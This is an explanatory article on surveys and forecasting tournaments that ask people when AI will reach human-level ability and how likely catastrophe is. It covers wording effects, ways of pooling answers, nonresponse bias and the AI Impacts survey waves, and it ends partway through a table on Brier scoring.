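# Surveys of what people expect from AI, and the scenario tools that use their answers

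## What these surveys ask and what scenario tools do with the answers

Researchers and pollsters survey people about what they expect artificial intelligence to be able to do, when, and with what consequences. In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 computer scientists how many years remained before computers showed intelligence at adult human level. Later surveys have covered conference audiences, thousands of AI researchers, economists, practised forecasters and random samples of the public. More recently, hobbyists, research groups and companies have built scenario tools, which are web pages or models that take a person's beliefs about AI as inputs and return the future those beliefs imply.

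Surveys and scenario tools both rely on belief elicitation, which means getting people to state what they expect in a form that others can compare or calculate with, such as a probability, a date or a position on a scale. The stated expectation may differ from what the person privately believes or would act on, and it depends a good deal on how the question was asked.

### Attitudes, preferences and expectations

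Questionnaires about AI tend to mix questions about attitudes (worry, hope), preferences about what should happen, and expectations about what will happen.

Pew Research Center (2026) regularly asks US adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026, while the share who were more excited fell from 18% to 9%. Because the question asks how people feel, no future event could show their answers to be mistaken.

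Preferences cannot be checked either. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. When asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research compared with now, 70% wanted more. Karger and Kuusela (2026) collected economic forecasts and policy preferences from both experts and the public. Experts strongly favoured targeted measures such as worker retraining, while the public also supported a job guarantee and a universal basic income. Two groups can disagree about policy because they expect different futures or because they want different things, and a researcher who asks only about policy cannot tell which.

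Expectations are different because people can later check them against what happened. Grace and colleagues asked when AI would be able to do each of 39 tasks, such as folding laundry, and researchers can see whether AI could do each task by a given date. A single outcome is not enough to judge a forecaster, though, because someone who gives 20% to something that then happens may still be well calibrated. Forecasting tournaments therefore score people over many questions. Some survey questions are also conditional. Respondents who assume that human-level AI will one day exist, and then judge its long-run effect on humanity, give answers that nobody can check for a very long time.

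Some questions also mix attitude with expectation. When asked how much concern various AI scenarios deserve, 86% of the researchers in the same survey chose "substantial" or "extreme" for the spread of false information. Grace and colleagues point out that a scenario might worry people because it is likely, because it would be disastrous, or both, and that the answers don't show which.

### Response formats

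An agreement scale, usually called a Likert scale, offers ordered answers. Grace and colleagues used one for the argument that AI systems doing nearly all research would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Respondents rated how likely the argument was to be broadly correct, and the median answer in 2016, 2022 and 2023 fell in the middle band, 41–60%. Numbered bands help because one person's "likely" may mean 55% and another's 90%, and a word alone can't be compared with how often things happen.

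Pew's excited-or-concerned question is multiple choice. Pew rotates the order of "excited" and "concerned" and keeps "equally" last to guard against people picking whatever they read first. The format is quick and easy to repeat every year, but it doesn't measure how strongly people feel, so someone mildly uneasy and someone terrified would choose the same answer.

In a free-number question, the respondent supplies the figure. Grace and colleagues asked for the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. Free numbers can be used in arithmetic, but surveys that ask for them often get many answers of exactly 50, some of which seem to mean "I don't know". Small probabilities are a bigger problem. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by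 a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked. Estimates were much lower when the question came with example odds of other rare events.

A slider lets people answer without naming a number but still records one. The AI Futures Framework, a web tool its maker explains in *Why I Built an AI Futures Framework Instead of Writing Another Prediction*, has 14 sliders for topics such as AI capability, physical automation and trust. Users set each one to match what they expect within the next decade. Sliders also distort answers in their own ways, which experimenters have studied separately.

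Researchers can ask how probable an event is by a given year (a fixed-year question) or by what year it reaches a given probability (a fixed-probability question). The two forms should be interchangeable. Grace and colleagues used both for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A random half of respondents gave the probability of HLMI within fixed horizons, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The other half gave the number of years within which they thought HLMI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving.

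The fixed-year group's answers put the 50% point 34 years away, and the fixed-probability group's put it 17 years away, though somebody with a settled view should give the same answer either way. This is a framing effect, a change in answers caused by a question's wording or format rather than its content. It had appeared in the earlier surveys too, always with later dates from the fixed-year form. Grace and colleagues do not know which form is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight. That is a reasonable compromise, but the headline date then depends partly on a decision about questionnaire design.

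### Who answers

Pollsters survey a sample, ideally one in which every member of the population has a known chance of selection. Pew recruits its panel from randomly chosen home addresses, so Pew Research Center (2026) can present its 5,119 respondents as representing all US adults. Weighting then corrects for groups that are over- or underrepresented. If graduates are 60% of a sample but 40% of the population, each graduate counts as two-thirds of a person and everyone else as one and a half. Weighting only works for traits that the pollster has measured, and the published margin of error (plus or minus 1.8 points for Pew's June 2026 survey of 3,488 people) covers only random sampling error. Neither deals with nonresponse bias, the error that arises when people who answer have different views from people who don't. Expert surveys are especially prone to it because most experts don't respond;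 only 15% of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues contacted took part.

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the philosophers Müller and Bostrom sent about 550 people a questionnaire in 2012 and 2013 on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which they defined as the ability to do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Overall, 31% replied, but the rate ranged from 65% among attendees of conferences on artificial general intelligence to 10% in a Greek professional association. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, refused, calling the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. If sceptics like him stay away, the answers will lean towards early dates. To check for this bias, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 non-respondents at random and pressed them by personal email. Three answered, and their dates were mostly no later than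 their groups' averages. Müller and Bostrom acknowledge that three replies settle very little, and those three may differ from the 25 who still did not answer.

### Combining many answers into one figure

Aggregation reduces many people's answers to one figure. Suppose three people put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 1%, 5% and 50%.

Answers of 1%, 5% and 50% have a mean of 56 ÷ 3, or about 18.7%, and a median of 5%. Their odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it does not, so 1% becomes 1 to 99, 5% becomes 1 to 19, and 50% becomes 1 to 1. Because there are three answers, the geometric mean of the odds is the cube root of their product. The product is 1/99 × 1/19 × 1 = 1/1,881, and its cube root is about 1/12.3. Odds of 1 to 12.3 correspond to a probability of 1 ÷ 13.3, or about 7.5%.

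The same three people's answers can produce a headline figure of 5%, 7.5% or 19%. Changing one answer at a time shows what causes the differences.

| The three answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18%, 20%, 22% | 20.0% | 20% | 19.9% |
| 1%, 5%, 50% | 18.7% | 5% | 7.5% |
| 1%, 5%, 90% | 32.0% | 5% | 14.4% |
| 0.01%, 5%, 50% | 18.3% | 5% | 1.7% |

When people roughly agree, the rule for combining their answers hardly matters. When their answers are spread out, the mean depends heavily on the highest one and barely changes if the lowest is 0.01% instead of 1%. The geometric mean of the odds is sensitive to both extremes, which makes it fragile. Under the convention in *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026), a paper on pooling forecasts made by language models, a single answer of 0% makes the combined forecast 0% unless someone else says 100%. The median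 doesn't depend on how extreme the highest and lowest answers are.

Opinions about advanced AI vary widely. On the extinction question, Grace and colleagues found a mean of 16.2% and a median of 5%, and a journalist could fairly report either. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave a 50% chance of HLMI by a median year of 2040 and a mean year of 2081. The mean is later because respondents could not choose a past year but could choose years as late as 5000. For a 90% chance, 28 of the 170 respondents chose "never". A median could count these answers as later than any year, but a mean cannot include them, and Müller and Bostrom left them out of their averages.

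People, mostly forecasters, have argued at length about which rule is best. The blog post *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example against using the geometric mean of the odds, which is the same as averaging log odds. Three experts consider three events, exactly one of which must happen. Each expert gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the others. By symmetry, each event should get a probability of one in three, which is what the mean gives. The geometric mean of the odds gives each about 32.5%, so the three add up to less than 100%. Commenters replied with an example about a lottery. If nine people put the chance of winning at 1 in 100 million and a tenth says 1 in 10, the mean is about 1 in 100, and the ticket looks worth buying. They also cited results from the forecasting site Metaculus, where medians and log-odds averages had been more accurate than the plain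 mean on resolved questions. That seems good evidence for similar questions, but it applies less easily to extinction, for which no such record can exist.

*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) shows that the correct pooling rule depends on how people's estimates relate to the evidence. Averaging is correct when one of several alternative readings of a situation applies and nobody knows which. If instead each person holds independent evidence and all began from the same starting probability, the correct rule is to multiply their odds without taking a root. If the three people above had each started at 50% and gathered separate evidence, their joint odds would be 1 to 1,881, a probability of about 0.05%. Survey respondents have mostly seen the same public evidence, so multiplying their odds would be a mistake, but the example shows how much the result depends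 on an assumption that survey reports seldom state.

Timing questions need one more step, since each respondent gives three points. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's points to estimate that person's probability for every year, including years the survey didn't ask about. They then averaged the curves and found the year in which the average reached 50%, which was 2047 for HLMI. Because this year comes from averaged probabilities, it may not be close to the year the middle respondent would have named.

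### Forecasts and scenarios

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, usually with a probability or a date. A scenario is a possible future worked out from stated assumptions, and it doesn't need a probability. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the AI company Anthropic, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) describe three scenarios for the United States, in which GDP in 2030 is 1.6%, 8.3% or 32% higher than it would be without AI. They write that the scenarios "are not predictions" and give them no probabilities.

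Forecasts and scenarios can be wrong in different ways. A forecast of 15% annual growth in 2030 is wrong if growth that year is ordinary. The most extreme of the three scenarios also has growth of 15% a year, but it assumes that AI by then performs almost half of today's cognitive work. Ordinary growth would count against that scenario only if AI were doing that much.

Planners like scenarios because they can prepare for an event without first agreeing how likely it is. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) compare this to defence planning, where officials prepare for a crisis over Taiwan even if they think it improbable. They recommend that governments use AI forecasts in the same way, as "scenario-structuring tools". The think tank CFG chose the five scenarios in *The future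 of AI* partly because they were thought-provoking, which is a sensible way to choose scenarios for testing policies but not for predicting the future.

A survey percentage can be mistaken for a probability. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* reports that about 10% of the Americans surveyed gave answers in line with the extreme scenario. That figure is a share of people, and polling more people would not turn it into the probability that the scenario will happen.

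### Three ways a tool can use an answer

The simplest tools match answers to an archetype, a ready-made named future. The AI Futures Framework has 13, with names such as "The Plateau" and "The Prosperity Paradox". A tool can do this by storing typical slider positions for each archetype and returning the nearest one. Suppose a user sets AI capability to 80 and job losses to 30. In a straight line, an archetype stored at 90 and 20 is about 14 points away and one stored at 50 and 50 is about 36 away, so the tool returns the first. This method always returns an archetype, even if the user's views resemble none of them. The result doesn't include a probability, and *13 Possible AI Futures*, by the Framework's maker, describes the archetypes as "13 lenses, not 13 forecasts".

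Other tools multiply answers along a tree of questions. Each question after the first asks for a conditional probability, the chance of something given that the earlier steps have happened. A user might give 60% to human-level AI this century, 40% to people losing control of it if it arrives, and 50% to that loss of control ending in catastrophe. The whole path then has a probability of 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 12%, and the other 88% is spread over the other branches. The result is the user's own forecast, and it is sensitive to small changes in the answers. Raising each answer by ten percentage points gives 21%, and lowering each by ten gives 6%, though few people could say with confidence whether they meant 40% or 50%.

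A simulation uses the answers as parameters, the numbers a model needs before it can run. Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 US adults when AI will manage various cognitive tasks, how widely people will use it, how much more productive it will make them, how far it will replace workers instead of assisting them, and how long a displaced worker will need to find a new job. In their model, AI that takes over tasks raises output and lowers demand for office and professional workers. Some of these workers must look for jobs in other occupations, which causes unemployment because the search is slow. The answers set the size of each effect, and the economists chose how the effects are linked and the model's other settings.

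The result of a tree or simulation also depends on when the answers are aggregated. If one person answers two questions in a tree with 10% and 90%, and another answers with 90% and 10%, each person's answers multiply to 9%. Averaging their answers to each question first gives 50% and 50%, which multiply to 25%, nearly three times what either person believes. Korinek and colleagues run their model on the median answers to their questions, which produces an economy close to the middle of their three scenarios. The typical respondent's own set of answers might produce a different one.

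## The AI Impacts surveys of machine-learning researchers

AI Impacts has given machine-learning researchers almost the same questionnaire four times since 2016. Earlier surveys about human-level AI asked different groups of experts different questions, so nobody could use them to tell whether expert opinion had changed. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, the first AI Impacts paper was the 16th most discussed paper in the world in 2017.

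### Earlier polls

Donald Michie's 67 respondents were British and American computer scientists working in or close to the field. Michie printed only a graph and a few lines of text, from which Müller and Bostrom recovered the answers. One per cent expected adult human-level intelligence in 10 years, 17% in 20, 19% in 50 and 25% in more than 50. These figures leave over a third of the respondents unaccounted for. Michie also asked about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered called it negligible, and most of the rest called it substantial.

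In 2006 Dartmouth College hosted AI@50, a conference held fifty years after the summer workshop there that launched the field. The organisers polled the audience using wireless voting devices. Of the 123 people who answered a question about when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, 41% chose "more than 50 years" and 41% chose "never". The organisers did not publish these figures but shared them with Müller and Bostrom.

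Six years later, Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave a median of 2040 for a 50% chance of HLMI, and only 4% said "never". The difference probably comes from the question and the people surveyed rather than a change of opinion. The Dartmouth question was about simulating every aspect of human intelligence, which is harder than doing most professions as well as a typical person. The Dartmouth audience also included veterans of the 1956 workshop, whereas Müller and Bostrom drew two of their four groups from conferences they had organised or hosted.

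In all four groups, the median year for an even chance of HLMI fell between 2040 and 2050, but the groups gave different estimates of the danger. The mean probability of an "existential catastrophe" was 24% among people from the conferences on artificial general intelligence, 18% among people from a conference on the philosophy of AI, 8% among the most-cited AI authors and 6% among the Greek professionals.

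### Who gets the questionnaire and what happens to the answers

In 2016 and 2022, AI Impacts invited researchers who had recently published at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, to take its surveys. Baobao Zhang and colleagues ran a follow-up in 2019, but they reworded many questions and changed the definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), so AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* treats much of their data as not comparable with the other two surveys.

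For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues recruited from six venues instead of two. They collected about 21,800 names from papers published the year before, found email addresses for 20,066 of them and reached 18,459. A pilot showed that a $50 reward raised the response rate substantially, so they offered it to everyone. The response rate was 15%, compared with 17% in 2022, when 738 people answered. Adding venues seems not to have spoiled the comparison between the two years, as respondents with and without NeurIPS or ICML papers differed by only about three months on the date of HLMI.

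Each respondent saw only part of the questionnaire, including four of the 39 tasks, so each task received around 250 estimates. Respondents were randomly assigned a question about either HLMI or full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. They were also randomly assigned either fixed-year or fixed-probability versions of all their timing questions. (For HLMI, the longest fixed horizon was 40 years instead of 50, an error in an earlier survey that the team kept so that results would stay comparable.) Random assignment makes the groups alike apart from luck, so a large difference between their answers must come from the questions. But because no one was asked about both HLMI and FAOL, nobody can check whether one person's views on the two are consistent.

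Grace and colleagues fit a curve to each person's answers and then average the curves. They enter "never" as 100 million years, so respondents who give that answer permanently lower the average. If one respondent in five said "never" throughout, the average could not rise above 80%, and it would reach 50% only when the other respondents averaged 62.5%.

Other analysts might choose a different curve or way of pooling. AI Impacts (2024) published Tom Adamczewski's reanalysis of the 2023 data, and the announcement, *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, points readers to open-source code they can use to try their own choices.

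### Four waves of answers

The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the 2023 results in October 2025. The pooled answers gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. For full automation of labor (FAOL), the corresponding years were 2037 and 2116.

Of the respondents, 68% thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. The median estimate was a 10% chance that machines vastly better than people at every profession would follow within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance within thirty years. Müller and Bostrom got 10% and 75% when they asked a similar question a decade earlier.

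AI Impacts ran a fourth wave in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the main results. The team wrote to 19,874 addresses, got 2,052 replies (10%), and kept 1,580 after removing people invited by mistake. The predicted date for HLMI moved earlier again.

| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap in years |
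|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The HLMI date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in the next fourteen months, which included the launch of ChatGPT. Expectations about particular tasks moved much less. For the 32 tasks that appeared in both 2022 and 2023, the 50% date came forward by one year on average. Respondents in 2023 gave later dates than the 2016 respondents had for 15 of the 18 tasks that go back to 2016. Researchers may have revised their distant dates so much more than their near ones because they concluded that progress would compound, or because their dates for events several decades away are only loosely based on what they know.

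The 2024 answers were about 21 months old when they were published, and researchers' views on the pace of AI progress may have shifted since. In 2023, 35% of researchers said slower AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity, and 38% said faster progress would. In 2024 both shares were 34%, though the share choosing "much slower" had grown from 5% to 9%. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, describes a newer survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Some of the difference may be due to wording, since that question offered stopping as a policy and AI Impacts asked about a rate of progress.

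### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

The definitions of HLMI and FAOL are nearly the same. Both use the same standard for machine performance. For both, respondents are asked to ignore roles such as jury service, where being human matters in itself, and to consider what is feasible, not what employers will adopt. HLMI covers every task and FAOL every occupation. Because occupations are made up of tasks, machines that beat people at every task should also beat them at every occupation, so FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI. However, researchers surveyed in 2023 predicted that FAOL would arrive 69 years after HLMI.

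Grace and colleagues say they do not know why researchers gave later dates for full automation of labor (FAOL) than for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). One difference they point to is that only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so the FAOL dates allow for wars and collapses. This can't explain much of the gap on its own. If the HLMI curve stands at 80% in 2116, disruption alone could lower the FAOL curve to 50% that year only if researchers put the chance of a disruption that halts progress at nearly 40%.

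The other difference is in the questions that came first. The FAOL group began by estimating when four occupations would be automated: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They then named an occupation that they thought would be among the last to be automated and estimated a date for it. They dated full automation last, with a hard-to-automate occupation and its date already in mind. Someone who had just given 2150 for that occupation could hardly give a much earlier date for all occupations.

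Still, part of the gap appears before respondents are asked to think of a last occupation. The pooled 2023 dates for surgeons and AI researchers are already later than the date for HLMI. Taken literally, these answers are inconsistent, because machines that were better than people at every task would already be better than surgeons. The likeliest reason is that people answer a question about "every task" from a general sense of how fast AI is moving, while a named job makes them think of particular things that could go wrong. The occupations they named as the last to be automated suggest something similar. Many AI researchers seem to expect work like their own to be among the last automated, since the largest category was "computer and mathematical" work, with 91 answers, ahead of the sciences with 77 and healthcare with 56.

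Respondents may also have considered adoption as well as feasibility, despite the instructions. Even careful readers make this mistake, as when Sarma and colleagues, reviewing these forecasts for RAND, write that the FAOL estimate requires economic deployment as well as capability. The question expressly excludes deployment.

A third estimate from the same survey is close to the one for HLMI. Respondents said how long they had worked in their area of AI and what fraction of the distance to human level it had covered in that time. If an area covered a quarter of the distance in five years, linear extrapolation gives 20 years for the whole distance. The median was 19 years, compared with 24 for HLMI and 93 for FAOL. This is weak support for the earlier date, because reaching human level in one area falls far short of reaching it on every task. A better test would be to give the same people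 both the HLMI and FAOL questions, in random order, and ask anyone whose dates conflict to explain.

### Answers that move with the wording

The two timing formats also gave different results, with the fixed-year answers in 2023 putting HLMI twice as far away as the fixed-probability answers did. One plausible reason is that asking for the year in which the chance of HLMI reaches 10%, 50% and 90% implies that it will reach those levels, while someone asked for the chance within ten years can answer 0.

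The 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys is meaningful even though the difference between the formats is larger, at 17 years, because the team used both formats in both years. Even the slower format gave 34 years in 2023, less than the 37 years that both formats combined gave in 2022. The surveys are better evidence of the direction in which opinion is moving than of the year to expect.

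AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports the results of three versions of a question about extinction. Each respondent saw one of the three.

| What might cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

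Losing control of AI is only one way that AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction by that route cannot be more probable than extinction from AI advances overall. Yet the respondents who were asked about loss of control gave higher answers. Psychologists have long known that a specific story can seem more likely than the general category it belongs to, and this apparently happens to AI researchers too.

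Every respondent also divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of HLMI, from extremely good to extremely bad. The mean for "extremely bad" was 9%, and 38% of respondents gave it at least 10%, compared with 41% to 51% on the three direct questions. The five-way question told respondents to assume that HLMI will exist, which should, if anything, raise their estimates. The estimates were probably lower because respondents had to leave room for four other outcomes.

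Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to the extinction question and discussed it together with effective altruism. Critics of that movement say its attention to speculative futures draws effort away from harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. The objection to the question has some force, because asking about a possibility can put it into people's heads. Portfolio mentions a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer in their own words. That result is compatible with the answers to the extinction question, because a person can give a catastrophe a 5% chance and still worry more about fake news.

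Grace and colleagues reply that the answers agree on what matters, since all the medians were 5% or 10% and a majority gave at least 5% on each question. That seems right up to a point. The survey shows that most of these researchers do not dismiss the risk, but the wording effects make it unwise to argue over whether the true figure is 5% or 10%.

### Objections and replies

The usual complaint is nonresponse bias, since 85% of those invited in 2023 did not answer. To reduce this bias, Grace and colleagues described the topic in their invitations only as the future of AI progress and offered $50, which gave people with no strong opinions a reason to take part. Of those who answered, 7.6% said they had thought "a great deal" about when human-level AI would arrive, so the survey did not attract mainly enthusiasts.

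The team also looked up public information on random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People working in industry were only 61% as common among the respondents. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to answer as the average invitee. These traits mostly had little to do with people's answers. But the check can't detect differences of opinion between respondents and non-respondents with the same job and number of citations, and it covers only researchers who publish. By the 2024 wave, the team thought staff at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because these companies now publish less at the venues from which the survey takes its names.

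This absence probably makes the dates later. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), and found academics more sceptical about explosive growth than people at the leading companies. Twenty-five interviews are too few to show how large the difference is. The published data give less reason to expect a difference on extinction, as the 2023 median estimate was 5% in both academia and industry.

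Another objection is that knowing how to build AI is different from knowing how to forecast it. Grace and colleagues agree that their respondents are experts in AI, not forecasting, and they count the framing effects as evidence against the accuracy of the answers. They reply that an average of many noisy guesses can be more accurate than most of the individual guesses, and that these researchers are among the people best placed to guess. The first point depends on the errors being independent, so that they cancel out. If most of the field is slow to update in the same way, averaging does not remove the shared error. Forecasting tournaments, which select people for their track record, are one alternative, but so far practised forecasters have not done better on AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months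 of progress and found that AI experts underestimated it, and that practised forecasters and the public underestimated it more.

Some respondents also gave answers that cannot be right. In 2023, 206 people gave an event a lower probability over a longer period than over a shorter one. Others gave probabilities that added up to 100%, apparently because they thought the question asked which period the event would fall in. The team removed these answers along with incomplete and non-numerical ones, about 1,350 out of 17,793. Removing under 8% of the answers is unlikely to have changed the results much. However, it only addresses contradictions within a single answer, while the larger contradictions, such as the gap between answers about tasks and about occupations, are between different people's answers.

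### Unsolved problems in mathematics

In 2023 researchers gave all but six of the 39 tasks an even chance of being feasible within ten years. The six were working out the equations that govern a virtual world, replicating a machine-learning paper, wiring a house, carrying out a machine-learning study and writing it up, routinely proving publishable theorems, and solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics. For the last task, the AI would have to solve one problem from a given list, such as the Millennium Prize problems, without further human help. Its 50% date was later than the one for HLMI, so it fell in 2047 or later.

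On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours, Live Science reported that month in *Why would you ruin your career?*. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by Buckmaster and a colleague, which OpenAI denies having seen. The dispute bears on whether the agents had human help in the sense the survey meant. Even so, the result came at least twenty years before the date by which the researchers' pooled estimates put the chance of AI doing the task at 50%.

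One early arrival does not prove the curve wrong, because a 50% date of 2047 or later leaves some probability for 2026. But the researchers misjudged the order as well as the speed. They ranked this task behind almost everything else on the list and expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years sooner. The result weakens the case for relying on these surveys to predict which abilities will come last. It does not show that HLMI has arrived, because HLMI also includes every physical task.

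### The same kind of question, put to other people

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting for leaders in the field of existential risk, surveyed attendees. Among the 59 who agreed to have their answers shared, the median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put an adapted version of the first AI Impacts question to an audience at Harvard University before a public event on the subject. The median answer was in the 40–60% band.

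| Who answered | What they judged | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment from AI, no time limit | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2024 | The same | 10% |
| AI safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause, before 2100 | 25% |
| Audience at a Harvard event | Nearly the same as the researchers, with "unimpeded" added and answers in bands | 40–60% |

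Most of the gap between the rows must come from who answered, because people who think the risk is tiny seldom work on preventing it or spend an evening hearing about it. The questions also differ, and two years of AI progress separate the first row from the last two, but the gap is far wider than the 5% to 10% range across which differences in wording moved the researchers' own median. Experienced forecasters in a 2022 tournament gave a much lower estimate, with a median of 0.38% for AI-caused extinction by 2100.

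The contrast is greater on dates. The summit's organisers defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI able to automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. They took most of their wording from the FAOL question, including the instruction to consider feasibility, not adoption. The median year for an even chance was 2033. The latest year any of the 59 respondents gave was 2045, half a century before the FAOL date that AI researchers had given fourteen months earlier. Requiring 90% of roles instead of all of them must account for some of this gap, since it lets respondents ignore the last occupations to be automated, which the AI Impacts questionnaire makes people think about. Several respondents said that physical work had pushed their dates back, and that they would have named earlier years for work done on a computer.

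The organisers warn that the sample of safety leaders leans towards people already convinced that the risks deserve attention, but this selection does not make them wrong. In the 2023 survey of researchers, the median probability of extinction was 9% among those who had thought a lot about the question and 5% among those who had thought little about it. Thinking about the risk may make people take it more seriously, or worried people may think about it more. Grace and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities, and a survey that asks each person once cannot separate them.

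## Forecasting tournaments and expert panels

The AI Impacts surveys go to people who know AI well but may not forecast well. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit whose chief scientist is the psychologist Philip Tetlock, also recruits people with a record of accurate forecasts and scores answers where it can. Its two main projects are a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity and an expert panel on AI that began in 2025.

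Tetlock's earlier research identified "superforecasters", the top performers in large tournaments on geopolitical questions. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study in which Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could tell events that would happen from events that would not as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. The tournament's longest questions looked 78 years ahead, and nobody has a forecasting record over that length of time.

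### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. Some were superforecasters, and the rest were specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics, climate and other fields relevant to human survival. The 172 questions ranged from AI test scores in 2024 to human extinction by 2100.

*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage process. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed their reasons in teams that contained only superforecasters or only experts. In the third stage, the organisers merged these into mixed teams. In the fourth, each team read a summary of another team's arguments and could revise its forecasts again. Participants could earn rewards for accuracy and for written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. The second reward gave participants a reason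 to share useful knowledge, which a forecaster who wants to win would otherwise do best to keep private.

The institute published the results in 2023, and *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* summarises them. A catastrophe here means that more than one person in ten dies within five years. Extinction includes the world's population falling below 5,000.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters (median) | Experts (median) |
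|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |

In the two AI rows, "experts" means the AI specialists, who thought extinction by AI was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did.

The organisers had hoped that combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill would produce agreed estimates. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that the two groups did not reach agreement, and that neither changed the other's views much in four months of discussion, even with money available for good arguments.

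Answers also varied hugely within the groups, which the medians don't show. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, a post by one analyst, converts the answers into yearly risks. Converting them back gives a median of about 1% by 2100 among the 163 participants who gave extinction from AI a probability above zero. One in twenty of them gave more than about 37%, and another one in twenty gave less than about one in a million. The highest answer was about 92%.

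The deadlock may have occurred because four months was too short, or because people on mixed teams did not engage with each other. The institute tested this in a smaller project with 22 people who disagreed about AI. The "concerned" group, made up of specialists, gave a median probability of 20% for an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, while the "sceptical" group, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. They looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would shift their views the most. Neither group changed its views substantially. The participants expected the answer to one of the best questions they found to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point.

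Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, discussed the split in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Much of it seems to come from different worldviews. The sceptics start from the view that the world usually changes slowly and that killing everyone is hard, so they want strong evidence before they move away from a low estimate. The concerned group gives more weight to the argument that a new kind of agent, more capable than people, makes the historical record a poor guide. If the split does come from worldviews, a few more years of data on AI capabilities would not bring the groups together, because they disagree about what the data would mean for 2100. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer, with the sceptics giving a median probability of 30% and the concerned group 40% to a broader set of severe harms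 from AI.

### How the Brier score works

The usual way to score a probability forecast is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 every time. A forecaster's overall score is the average over all questions.

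Scoring forecasts by their squared error gives people a reason to state what they believe. A forecaster who thinks an event is 70% likely expects a better score from reporting 70% than from rounding up or down.

| Stated probability | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't | Score the forecaster should expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
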